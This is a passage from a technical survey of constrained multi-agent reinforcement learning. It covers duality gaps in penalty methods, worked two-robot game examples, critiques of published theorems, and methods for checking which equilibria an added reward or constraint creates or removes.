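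When their cost is c, independent robots can earn a reward of at most 3 − 2√c + 3c. On a graph of reward against cost, this curve lies below the straight line from (0, 3) to (1, 4) except at its ends, so a line touching it from above can touch it only there. With a shared signal, the robots can reach any point on the straight line, including the fair coin toss, which earns 3.5 at a cost of 1/2. The gap between the line and the curve is the reward the robots lose by acting independently.

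The gap is 0.10 at a threshold of α = 0.1, peaks at 0.44 when α = 4/9, and falls to 0.19 at α = 0.8. The best fixed multiplier, however, is 1 at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so tightening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 changes neither the multiplier nor which two policies tie.

The result of a training run depends on how the robots carry out step 2. Suppose η is 0.1 and the robots find the best joint policy for the current multiplier λ in every round. They both go fast while λ rises to 1 in steps of 0.05, then alternate between both fast and both slow as λ oscillates around 1. Whether the final policy is safe depends on the round in which training stops.

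If the robots instead continue from their previous policies and start out fast, they stay fast until λ passes 2, after about 40 rounds. Then both slow down and the cost drops to 0, so λ falls back to 0. The robots still stay slow, because both going slow is an equilibrium at every λ. This run ends safely with a reward of 3, below the 3.09 they could have had.

### Cooperative teams in general

The same problem can arise in any team with a shared reward. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) writes the team's problem in terms of occupancy measures for joint actions. Rewards and costs are still linear in these measures, but requiring the agents to act independently adds quadratic equations. In a game with one state and two robots, for example, the probability that both go fast must equal the product of their separate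 probabilities. These equations make the set of achievable measures nonconvex, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for problems of this form.

Chen and colleagues show that the gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy requires coordinated randomness. With a fixed multiplier, an unconstrained team always has a deterministic optimal policy, which the agents can follow without a shared signal. Coordinating their randomness can therefore change the best feasible reward but not the dual bound. In the paper's example, the gap is 3/4.

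They also bound the constraint violation in a randomly chosen round of training, weighting each violation by the cap on its multiplier. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, but another, equal to twice the gap, does not shrink. An alternative algorithm that works directly on the constrained problem avoids this term but has its own error, which vanishes only if the value function factorises across agents in a particular way. Chen and colleagues construct one problem where the multiplier method always produces infeasible policies while the direct algorithm converges to the optimum, and another where the opposite happens.

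### Two theorems that assert a zero gap

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) state in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that the gap is zero in potential games under the strong Slater condition. The robot game meets this condition but has a gap of 0.41, so the theorem cannot hold for independent policies.

The error is the proof's assumption that the distributions over play that policies can produce form a convex set. This is true if the agents can randomise jointly, but not if they act independently. For example, averaging "both slow" and "both fast" gives the shared coin toss, which no pair of independent policies can reproduce. The proof follows an earlier one for correlated equilibria, where the assumption is correct.

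As printed, the paper's dual problem also maximises only over policies that already meet the limit. The duality gap is then trivially zero, because setting λ = 0 gives back the original constrained problem. But the algorithm trains agents on penalised rewards without that restriction.

Feng and colleagues' algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from the training rounds, and they state that the policy's expected violation shrinks towards the accuracy of step 2. But in the robot game, if the robots find the best joint policy each time, about half the rounds have a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of 0, so the expected violation stays near 1/4 however long training lasts.

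*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) makes a similar claim for teams whose members observe different things and share no source of randomness. The proof lets each agent draw its policy from its own distribution and treats the penalised cost as convex over combinations of these distributions. But averaging two such combinations generally correlates the agents' draws, which the setup does not allow. If the robots play the example game once and then enter a state with no further rewards or costs, the problem meets the theorem's assumptions but still has a gap of 0.41.

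Repeated play can close the gap if policies may depend on time. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, the robots can coordinate without a shared coin by agreeing in advance to go fast on a set of steps that carry exactly half of the total weight.

### One multiplier or one for each agent

With the limit pq ≤ 1/2, every point on the curve pq = 1/2 is a constrained equilibrium, but most of these points need a different multiplier for each robot. Robot 1 gains nothing by changing p if its multiplier is 3 − 1/q, and robot 2 gains nothing by changing q if its multiplier is 3 − 1/p.

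| Constrained equilibrium (p, q) | Robot 1's multiplier | Robot 2's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| (0.8, 0.625) | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| (1, 1/2) | anything from 0 to 1 | 2 |

The robot with the larger multiplier goes fast less often. A program that gives both robots the same multiplier can therefore support only the symmetric point on this curve.

In 1965, Rosen introduced the idea of fixing the ratio between agents' multipliers. *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria* (Shikhman, 2022) fixes a positive number rᵢ for each agent and calls a constrained equilibrium normalised if, for each shared constraint, rᵢ times agent i's multiplier is the same for every agent. Equal values of rᵢ give equal multipliers. In the robot game, each ratio selects one point on the curve, so setting the ratio decides which robot gives way.

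With equal multipliers, every agent faces the same penalty per unit. In the earlier example of a shared budget, where agent 1 earns 3 per unit and agent 2 earns 1, only one of the many equilibrium splits remains, the one that gives everything to agent 1. A penalty high enough to stop agent 1 from using more exceeds what agent 2 earns per unit, so agent 2 uses none.

Rosen proved that a normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of positive rᵢ if each agent's reward is concave in its own choice, the feasible region is convex and bounded, and some point satisfies every constraint strictly. Shikhman shows that normalised equilibria are isolated points in all but exceptional games, even without convexity. By contrast, the full set of constrained equilibria often contains curves or surfaces.

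Some constrained equilibria are not normalised for any ratio. Suppose agent 1 wants exactly 0.4 of the budget and agent 2 wants as much as it can get. If they take 0.4 and 0.6, the limit binds, but agent 1's multiplier is zero because it would not take more even without the limit. Agent 2's multiplier is positive, so no positive rᵢ can make the two match.

### Charging only for the excess

A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the penalised game has the same equilibria as the constrained game. Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, develop a theory of such penalties for games whose constraints link the players' choices, extending earlier results for single optimisation problems. A common form charges nothing below the limit and a steep rate above it:

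ρ · max(0, C(π) − α).

In the robot game, any penalty rate ρ above 2 gives the same equilibria as the constraint. Above the limit, robot 1's reward changes at rate (3 − ρ)q − 1 as p rises. This is negative for every q when ρ exceeds 2, so no infeasible joint policy can be an equilibrium. On the curve, robot 1 gains by raising p up to the limit and loses by going further, so it stays there, and the same is true of robot 2. The equilibria are therefore (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and the whole curve. One rate works for both robots because it only has to exceed the larger of their two multipliers.

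This penalty also changes the policies the robots learn. Once they reach the limit, small gradient steps take them back and forth across it, and they drift along the curve towards (0.71, 0.71), the best feasible joint policy. The ordinary penalty pushed them away from that point. Robots that start with p + q below 2/3 still learn to always go slow.

The charge depends on an expected cost, so it cannot be part of the reward for a single trip. Charging ρ every time both robots go fast would be the ordinary penalty again. Instead, the program has to estimate the cost over many trips, apply the per-trip penalty when the estimate is above the limit, and remove it otherwise. With 100 trips per estimate, the standard error near the limit is 0.05, so the expected cost would fluctuate around the limit rather than stay below it.

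### Algorithms that keep the constraint

Alatur and colleagues avoid the duality gap by having agents take turns. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent's constrained problem has no such gap. The algorithm starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best feasible response, and only the agent with the largest gain switches. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2.

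In potential games, this process ends at an ε-approximate constrained equilibrium. When the agents must learn the game by sampling, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε³ if they have a simulator that can start from any state, and roughly as 1/ε⁵ if they don't, under extra assumptions that keep exploration safe. The process may not reach the best equilibrium. For example, robots that start at (0, 0) stop there immediately.

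Taking turns requires coordination during training. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method without this requirement, in which each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. In each round, the agents solve a simpler problem in which quadratic terms discourage large changes to the current policy and make both the objective and the constraint convex. Jordan and colleagues prove that the method converges to approximate constrained equilibria under technical conditions on the constraint, and illustrate it on a pollution tax and an energy market.

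A third approach lets the policies keep changing. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025), the agents, whose rewards can differ, find an equilibrium of the penalised game, play it for a fixed period, update the multiplier from the costs they incur, and repeat indefinitely. Das, Paternain and colleagues prove that the resulting sequence of policies meets the limits on long-run average costs with probability 1 and is a constrained equilibrium in time-varying policies.

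If the robots find the best equilibrium each time, they alternate between fast and slow periods, using the multiplier as a shared signal, for an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of 1/2. But the guarantee does not cover how good the equilibria are: if the solver always returns the slow equilibrium, the multiplier stays at 0 and the robots earn 3. Das and colleagues also point out that the method does not give a stationary policy. The multiplier has to keep updating after deployment, because a designer who freezes the agents at one moment may freeze them in a fast period.

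### What the penalty measures

Even with no duality gap, the usual penalty controls only an average. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider limits of the form C(x) ≤ 0 on the state x, such as a voltage limit in a power network. If C is −1 in 90% of states visited and +5 in the other 10%, its average is −0.4, which satisfies the averaged constraint even though the system breaks the limit a tenth of the time.

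They propose two replacements for C in the penalty. The first is 1 when C reaches a chosen level and 0 otherwise, minus an allowed probability δ, which limits how often bad states occur. The second is the amount by which C exceeds a chosen level, minus an allowance, which limits the average severity of the worst cases. Both use discounted averages, so they give more weight to the near future. Neither removes the duality gap. In the robot game, the first changes nothing because the cost is already 0 or 1.

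Each update to the multiplier λ changes the agents' rewards, which makes their value estimates outdated. Tabas and colleagues address this by learning the values of reward and cost separately and combining them as V_R − λV_C, so the estimate adjusts as soon as λ changes. In their simulations, this sped up convergence to a safe joint policy.

### Fair workloads in a simulated hospital

*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) used an adaptive multiplier to balance the work of three agents that resuscitate a patient in a simulated hospital. It measured fairness with Jain's index, (Σwᵢ)²/(nΣwᵢ²), where wᵢ is the number of tasks agent i completes. For three agents, the index is 1 when they all complete the same number of tasks and 1/3 when one agent completes them all. The multiplier could not exceed 20, and each setting had five training runs.

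| Method | Task success | Multiplier | Fairness index | Episodes reported as meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.87 | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| Threshold 0.55 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Threshold 0.65 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 0.86 | 20.0 | 0.93 | 99% |

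The adaptive method produced fairer workloads without a clear loss in task success, though the gain in fairness was statistically significant only at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The reported compliance rates are doubtful. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would be at least 0.74, but the table gives 0.67, so the last two columns cannot describe the same episodes.

At the strictest threshold, the multiplier ended at its cap in all five runs. There it acts as a fixed penalty, so the result depends on the designer's choice of cap. Oddly, a fixed penalty of 30 gave an index of only 0.47, while a multiplier of 20 gave 0.93. The fixed-penalty versions follow an earlier reward design, so the two methods may differ in more than whether the weight adapts. Ekpo and colleagues prove a zero gap only under convexity assumptions that, as they acknowledge, neural networks typically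 do not satisfy.

### Agreeing on a multiplier

In some games, independent agents face no gap because the total cost is the sum of their individual costs. In Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, buildings with batteries share a limit on their average electricity use. One building's actions do not affect another's state, and total reward and total use are sums over buildings. The expected totals are therefore the same whether or not the buildings coordinate their randomness, so a shared signal would not help. The robots' cost, by contrast, is a product of their probabilities.

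Each building trains a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input, so the policy can respond when the multiplier changes. During operation, each building adjusts its own copy of the multiplier by comparing its use with an equal share of the limit, then moves that copy towards the average of its neighbours' copies. This lets the copies approach a common value without a central controller.

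The main experiment capped use at 27% of peak demand and included two buildings that needed twice as much electricity as the others. When the buildings shared their multipliers, the multipliers converged to a common value, and the buildings stayed within the cap and met their demand. Without sharing, the two larger buildings could not reduce their use to an equal share, and their multipliers rose to the maximum of 15. The group still stayed under the cap, but only by postponing more and more demand, a failure that checking the constraint alone would have missed.

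Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained agents with fixed multipliers, one for the cap and one for unmet demand. Only 7 of the 414 pairs they tried kept use within the cap without letting the backlog of unmet demand keep growing. The adaptive method's cost was within 0.2% of a centralised solution's, and the method ran with up to 1,000 agents. It does not extend to traffic or teams of robots, where one agent's actions change what happens to the others.

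## How designers can check for changed equilibria

Training agents after adding a penalty or a limit usually gives the designer one joint policy, not a list of equilibria. To find out how the change affected the equilibria, the designer can test the added reward itself, measure how much each agent could gain by deviating from the learned policy, solve a small version of the game completely, and train from many starting points. Testing the added reward doesn't require trained agents, so the designer can do it first.

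### Testing the added reward

A potential-based term F has the same discounted total along any two paths with the same start, end and length, because the potentials in between cancel. The lengths must match because discounting depends on the number of steps. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, study tests based on this property. The simplest checks whether, for any states s and s″, the total F(s, s′) + γF(s′, s″) is the same for every state s′ that can link them in two steps. They prove that passing this test is enough to show that F is potential-based if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state.

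Without that condition, the two-step test can pass a harmful bonus. The beam game has only a dock, a halfway point and a goal, and no two different two-step paths share a start and an end. The test therefore has nothing to compare and passes the bonus of 1 for reaching the halfway point, even though that bonus removed the good equilibrium. The problem shows up in three-step paths from the halfway point to the goal. The robots can return to the dock and then deliver, which earns a bonus worth 0.9, or deliver at once and stay at the goal, which earns none.

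A designer who can list every transition does not need to try longer and longer paths. If F comes from a bounded potential Φ, its discounted total along any endless path from s is −Φ(s). The designer can therefore follow one endless path from each state s, take minus the total as a candidate for Φ(s), and check that F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition.

In the beam game, the candidate potentials are −5.26 at the dock and −4.74 at the halfway point, calculated from moving back and forth forever, and 0 at the goal, calculated from staying there. These potentials reproduce the bonus on every move between the dock and the halfway point. But they would require a bonus of 4.74 on delivery, and the actual bonus is 0. The difference is the value of the future bonuses that the robots give up by finishing the job.

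The designer should take F from the running code, use the learner's discount factor, and treat each terminal state as a state with zero reward that play never leaves. The check then also catches mismatched discount factors and nonzero potentials at the end of an episode. It can miss errors on possible transitions absent from the training logs.

A reward term can fail the test without changing the equilibria. A progress bonus of 0.5 also fails, but it leaves both equilibria of the beam game in place. Jenner and colleagues show how to split any such term into a potential-based part and a remainder with the smallest possible weighted sum of squares. The earlier bound on the effect of small changes then applies to the remainder alone.

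### Deviation gains at a learned policy

The next check applies to one joint policy, such as the result of a training run. The designer holds the policy fixed and computes each agent's best response twice, once in the original game and once in the game modified by the new rewards and constraints. The largest gain any agent would get by switching to its best response in each game shows whether the policy is an equilibrium of both games, one, or neither.

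| Largest gain in the original game | In the modified game | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Feasible, and no agent gains | Kept |
| Positive | Feasible, and no agent gains | New |
| Zero | Infeasible, or some agent gains | Lost |
| Positive | Infeasible, or some agent gains | An equilibrium of neither game |

If the designer has both changed the rewards and added a constraint, a third calculation using the new rewards without the constraint separates their effects. If an agent could gain by deviating from the policy without the constraint, but no agent could with it, the policy is an equilibrium only because of the constraint.

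Let r̄, c̄ and P̄ be agent i's rewards, costs and transition probabilities, averaged over the other agents' actions under their fixed policies. Its best response within the limit solves a linear program over its occupancy measure μ(s, aᵢ). The program is to maximise

Σ μ(s, aᵢ) r̄(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ)

subject to μ(s, aᵢ) ≥ 0, Σ μ(s, aᵢ) c̄(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ) ≤ α, and the same flow equations as in the feasibility program, with P̄ in place of P. Leaving out the cost limit gives the unconstrained best response.

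In the robot game with the limit pq ≤ 1/2, suppose robot 2 goes fast with probability 0.707. Robot 1 then expects 3.41 from going fast and 2.29 from going slow, so its program is to maximise

3.41p + 2.29(1 − p) subject to 0.707p ≤ 1/2 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The solution is p = 0.707. If robot 1 already uses that policy, its gain is zero. Without the limit, it would choose p = 1 and gain 0.33, so this equilibrium exists only because of the constraint. The solver also returns the multiplier found earlier for this policy, 1.59, which is the reward robot 1 would gain per unit of extra allowance. At (1/3, 1/3), both gains and the multiplier are zero.

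The table gives each robot's deviation gain at five joint policies, first in the original game, then with the limit, and then with the limit replaced by a penalty of 1 for going fast together.

| (p, q) | Original game | Limit of 1/2 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, kept | 0, kept |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0, kept | 0.11, lost |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.19, neither | 0.08, neither |
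| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 | 0, new | 0.12, neither |
| (1, 1) | 0 | Infeasible, lost | 0, kept |

The gains in the original game are almost the same at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.71, 0.71), so a designer cannot tell from them that only the second is an equilibrium under the limit. Checking every agent also matters, because at (1, 1/2) robot 1 would gain nothing by ignoring the limit, but robot 2 would gain 1.

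Under a constraint, the test must include randomised deviations. Many programs search only for deterministic best responses, which is enough when there are no constraints. At (0.6, 0.6), robot 1 has two deterministic alternatives. Always going slow lowers its reward from 2.88 to 2.40, and always going fast breaks the limit. A program that checked only these two would wrongly report an equilibrium, because it would miss the gain of 0.19 from going fast 83% of the time. For correlated equilibria, Ni and colleagues prove that the designer can ignore deviations that depend on the history of play, as long as the test includes randomised ones that depend on the current state and the recommended action.

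A designer who measures gains only from the start of play also learns little about states that the agents never reach. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives an example in which two people are asked in turn to sign a document, and both earn money only if both sign. If each plans never to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone. But if the first person did sign, the second would gain by signing too. The plans are therefore an equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, which must hold after every possible history. If faults or disturbances could push the agents into unfamiliar states, the designer should also compute the gains starting from those states.

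These calculations are quick if the designer can list the states and the policies have no memory, but they can become very slow otherwise. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) studies agents with finite memory that try to reach goal states before a deadline. It proves that checking whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the game's description. The subgame-perfect condition is stricter but probably easier to check, because checking it needs only a polynomial amount of memory. A computer can do much of that work in parallel, but finding a best response involves steps that have to happen in sequence.

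### When best responses have to be learned

In large games, computing exact best responses is infeasible. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) instead trains a new agent by reinforcement learning against the frozen policies of the others. The new agent may not find the best response, so its gain is a lower bound on the true deviation gain. A gain of 0.33 therefore shows that the joint policy is not an equilibrium, but no gain may only mean that the new agent trained too little. *Approximate exploitability* also suggests recording how much training the new agent needs before it can exploit the others.

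A check can also overstate the gain from deviating. A designer who tries many deviations and reports the best score will tend to pick a lucky one, so the final estimate should come from fresh runs. Under a constraint, a deviation can also appear profitable because it slightly exceeds the limit. At (0.71, 0.71), exceeding the limit by 0.05 adds about 1.59 × 0.05 = 0.08 to the measured gain. A gain of that size is therefore weak evidence of a profitable deviation if the cost estimate could be off by 0.05.

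Ruling out small gains takes many trips. With 100 trips for the current policy and 100 for the deviation, the standard error of the gain at (0.71, 0.71) is about 0.13, which is just small enough to detect a gain of 0.33. To rule out a gain of 0.01, the standard error would have to fall to 0.005, which would take about 69,000 trips for each policy.

A small deviation gain is weaker evidence of equilibrium if the agents were trained to minimise it. The methods in *ApproxED* (2023), for example, adjust the joint policy to minimise deviation gains estimated with learned best responses. The agents may learn policies that those best-response networks cannot exploit but better ones could. The designer should therefore repeat the test with newly trained deviators, preferably using a different algorithm.

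### Solving a small version of the game

Finding one equilibrium does not show what other equilibria exist. To find the others, the designer can build a version of the game with fewer agents and states, compute all of its equilibria, and repeat this for different values of the reward weight or constraint threshold.

For two agents with two actions each and one state, a grid search is enough. In the robot game, steps of 0.01 in p and q give 10,201 joint policies, and the designer can compute the deviation gains at each. The search needs a small tolerance because equilibria can fall between grid points. At (0.33, 0.33), for example, the gain is 0.003 instead of zero.

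Grids quickly become too large as states are added. The ten-room version of the game has 1,048,576 deterministic joint policies, few enough to check one by one. But checking them would find only 1,024 of the game's 59,049 equilibria, because in the others the robots randomise in at least one room.

Varying two settings together can reveal effects that varying each one separately misses. The table combines a penalty λ, applied when both robots go fast, with a limit on how often both go fast. "Mixed" is the equilibrium where each robot goes fast with probability 1/(3 − λ). "Curve" means the equilibria exactly at the limit, for which the table gives the range of p.

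| Penalty λ | No limit | Limit of 1/2 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both slow, mixed, both fast | Both slow, mixed, curve (0.5 to 1) | Both slow, mixed, curve (0.33 to 0.6) |
| 1 | Both slow, mixed, both fast | Both slow, mixed, curve (0.5 to 1) | Both slow |
| 1.5 | Both slow, mixed, both fast | Both slow, mixed, curve (0.67 to 0.75) | Both slow |
| 1.6 | Both slow, mixed, both fast | Both slow | Both slow |
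| 2.1 | Both slow | Both slow | Both slow |

To leave only the slow equilibrium, a penalty λ alone must exceed 2, and a limit alone must be below 1/9. A penalty of 1.6 combined with a limit of 1/2 is also enough. An equilibrium on the curve requires each robot to go fast with probability at least 1/(3 − λ), so for penalties below 2, the curve and the mixed equilibrium both disappear once the limit is below 1/(3 − λ)². With a limit of 1/2, they disappear once λ passes about 1.586. A designer without the formula could find this threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between 1.5 and 1.6.

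The critical values may differ in the full game, because the weight needed for cooperation can rise or fall as a group grows (see the section on shared rewards). The designer can repeat the sweep with three and four agents to see which way that weight moves.

Sometimes a simple comparison proves that there is only one equilibrium. At a penalty of 2.1, each robot earns more by going slow whether its partner is slow (3 instead of 2) or fast (2 instead of 1.9), so the only equilibrium is for both to go slow. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to redesign reward tables whose entries must come from a fixed list, such as exam grades or whole-dollar wages. They show that two different values are enough to make a chosen action strictly best for every player.

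In two-player zero-sum games, designers need three values, but a weaker condition is sufficient. If each player would strictly lose by deviating alone from a pair of actions, that pair is the only equilibrium, even among correlated equilibria. This is not true of all games, since the robot game without a penalty has two such equilibria.

### Training from many starting points

Solving the game shows which equilibria exist, but not which ones the agents will learn. To estimate this, the designer can train the agents from many random starting points and count how often they reach each equilibrium.

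Detecting a rare outcome takes more runs than most experiments include. At a penalty of 1.9, both robots going fast is still an equilibrium, but gradient learning reaches it from only about 1.7% of random starts. An experiment with 20 runs would miss it 72% of the time, and it takes 180 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the share of starts that lead to the outcome.

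Random starts may also be unrepresentative. If the designer adds a penalty to a system already in use, the agents will start from their old policies. Robots that already go fast will continue to do so at a penalty of 1.9, even if robots with random starts rarely learn to. The designer should include the old policies among the starting points, along with slightly disturbed versions of each equilibrium found in the small game. If learning moves away from an equilibrium after a small disturbance, as it does from the mixed one here, the agents are unlikely to stay there.

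The amount of exploration also affects which equilibrium agents reach. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with noisy choices select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another one gives a higher reward. In a two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more against a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin. Suppose each robot receives a bonus of 0.6 for going slow. Each robot still earns more when both go fast than when both go slow, 4 compared with 3.6. But against a coin-tossing partner, going slow earns 3.1 and going fast earns 3, so noisy learners would tend to go slow. Without noise, 44% of random starts would lead to both going fast.

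The designer should record what the agents do as well as the rewards they receive. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained groups of two to ten agents that repeatedly competed for one large reward. Ideally, the agents would take turns winning it. With three or more agents, a standard index of reward equality was above 0.92 out of 1, yet the trained agents scored 7% to 35% worse on a measure of turn-taking than agents acting at random. The trained agents' total rewards were similar, but some agents waited much longer than others between wins.

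### Checking a property in every equilibrium

Even many training runs cover only the equilibria they happen to reach. Rational verification is a branch of formal methods for checking whether a property holds in some or all equilibria of a game. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a program that can check both. The user supplies a model of the system, then writes each agent's goal and the property to check in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robots never collide" or "every request eventually gets a reply".

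*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) covers agents that maximise their average reward over endless play. Its method for finding an equilibrium with a given property has three steps:

1. For each agent and state, compute the highest average reward that the agent can secure if all the others work against it. This is its punishment value.
2. Choose a level zᵢ for each agent from these values. Remove every joint move from which some agent could deviate to a state where its punishment value is above zᵢ.
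3. Search the remaining moves for an endless path that satisfies the property and pays each agent at least zᵢ.

The property holds in some equilibrium exactly when such a path exists for some choice of levels. To check whether the property holds in every equilibrium, the program searches for a path that violates it.

Suppose the two robots play the example game forever without randomising. Each can limit the other to an average reward of 3 by always going slow, so any pattern that gives both an average of at least 3 is an equilibrium outcome. They could always go slow, always go fast, or alternate. The property "the robots eventually stop going fast together" therefore holds in some equilibria but not all.

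Some of these equilibria depend on threats. For instance, the robots could both go fast in two rounds out of every three and choose different speeds in the third, earning an average of 3.33 each. Either could earn more in the third round by matching its partner's speed, but the partner would then go slow forever and hold it to an average of 3. Agents trained without memory cannot make such threats, so they may not be able to learn a counterexample found this way. Equilibria in which agents randomise need a separate check.

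*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) also covers the related problem of checking whether every joint policy in a given set is an equilibrium. This would suit a designer who has to approve a family of similar policies.

A claim about every equilibrium is automatically true if there are none, so any such claim would pass for the row and column game with a variance penalty, which has no equilibrium. Brice points out a similar problem for subgame-perfect equilibria in average-reward games. A controller could pass verification by leaving the other agents with no stable response. Brice proposes finding the smallest ε for which an ε-approximate equilibrium exists, then checking the property in all ε-approximate equilibria for that ε.

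### Equilibrium design

A designer who finds an unwanted equilibrium may be able to remove it by subsidizing the agents. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2021), the designer has a fixed budget for subsidies, which agents receive for visiting particular states. Weak implementation requires the desired property to hold in at least one equilibrium. Strong implementation requires that an equilibrium exists and that the property holds in all of them.

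Weak and strong implementation can differ greatly in how much the designer must change the rewards. Suppose the robots again play forever without randomising, and the designer wants them to keep returning to the outcome where both go slow. Weak implementation requires no change, because always going slow together is already an equilibrium. Strong implementation also has to remove the equilibrium where both always go fast and earn 4.

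Paying the robots extra when both go slow cannot do this, however large the payment, because a robot that slows down alone still earns only 2, and its partner can keep going fast. The designer must also pay for slowing down alone. The cheapest whole-number scheme offers robot 1 an extra 2 when both go slow and an extra 3 when it alone goes slow. Robot 1 can then guarantee itself 5 by going slow, so in every equilibrium it goes slow in nearly all rounds, and robot 2 does best by matching it. The scheme costs 2 + 3 = 5, because Gutierrez and colleagues count each promised payment once, not every time a robot collects it.

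Weak and strong implementation are both PSPACE-complete for properties in full temporal logic. For a simpler class of properties about what happens infinitely often, weak implementation is NP-complete, and strong implementation is probably harder because the designer has to find a subsidy scheme and then rule out every bad equilibrium under it.

### Limits on what any algorithm can check

Finding an equilibrium that meets payoff requirements is much harder than checking one that training has already produced. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such an equilibrium exists. Henzinger and Thejaswini give an exponential-time algorithm for the approximate version, but they also prove that this version is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. Their algorithm records each agent's payoff and the best payoff it could get by deviating, the same two numbers that the deviation-gain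 test compares.

Restricting the agents to policies without memory makes the question decidable, but Asadi, Brice and colleagues prove in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Stochastic Graph Games* that even the approximate version is NP-hard. They also construct five-player games where the only equilibria that meet the requirements use probabilities so small that the number of digits needed to write them as decimals grows exponentially with the size of the game. A grid search could easily miss such equilibria.

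Correlated equilibria are usually easier to work with than Nash equilibria. In a one-step game without constraints, linear inequalities define the whole set of correlated equilibria, so the set is convex. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) relies on this convexity to train a system that designs incentives, and describes several obstacles to doing the same with Nash equilibria.

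Constraints can make correlated equilibria much harder to compute. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding even one approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when one player's allowed deviations depend on the others' play. PPAD-complete problems, which include computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. In the proof, constraints force pairs of players to use each action equally often, which turns the problem into finding a Nash equilibrium of another game.

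Many states can have the same effect, even without constraints. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) studies a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents must decide whether to follow the shared signal before seeing their recommended action. The paper proves that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete if policies depend only on the current state, even when there are two players with two actions each and only one player can affect the next state.
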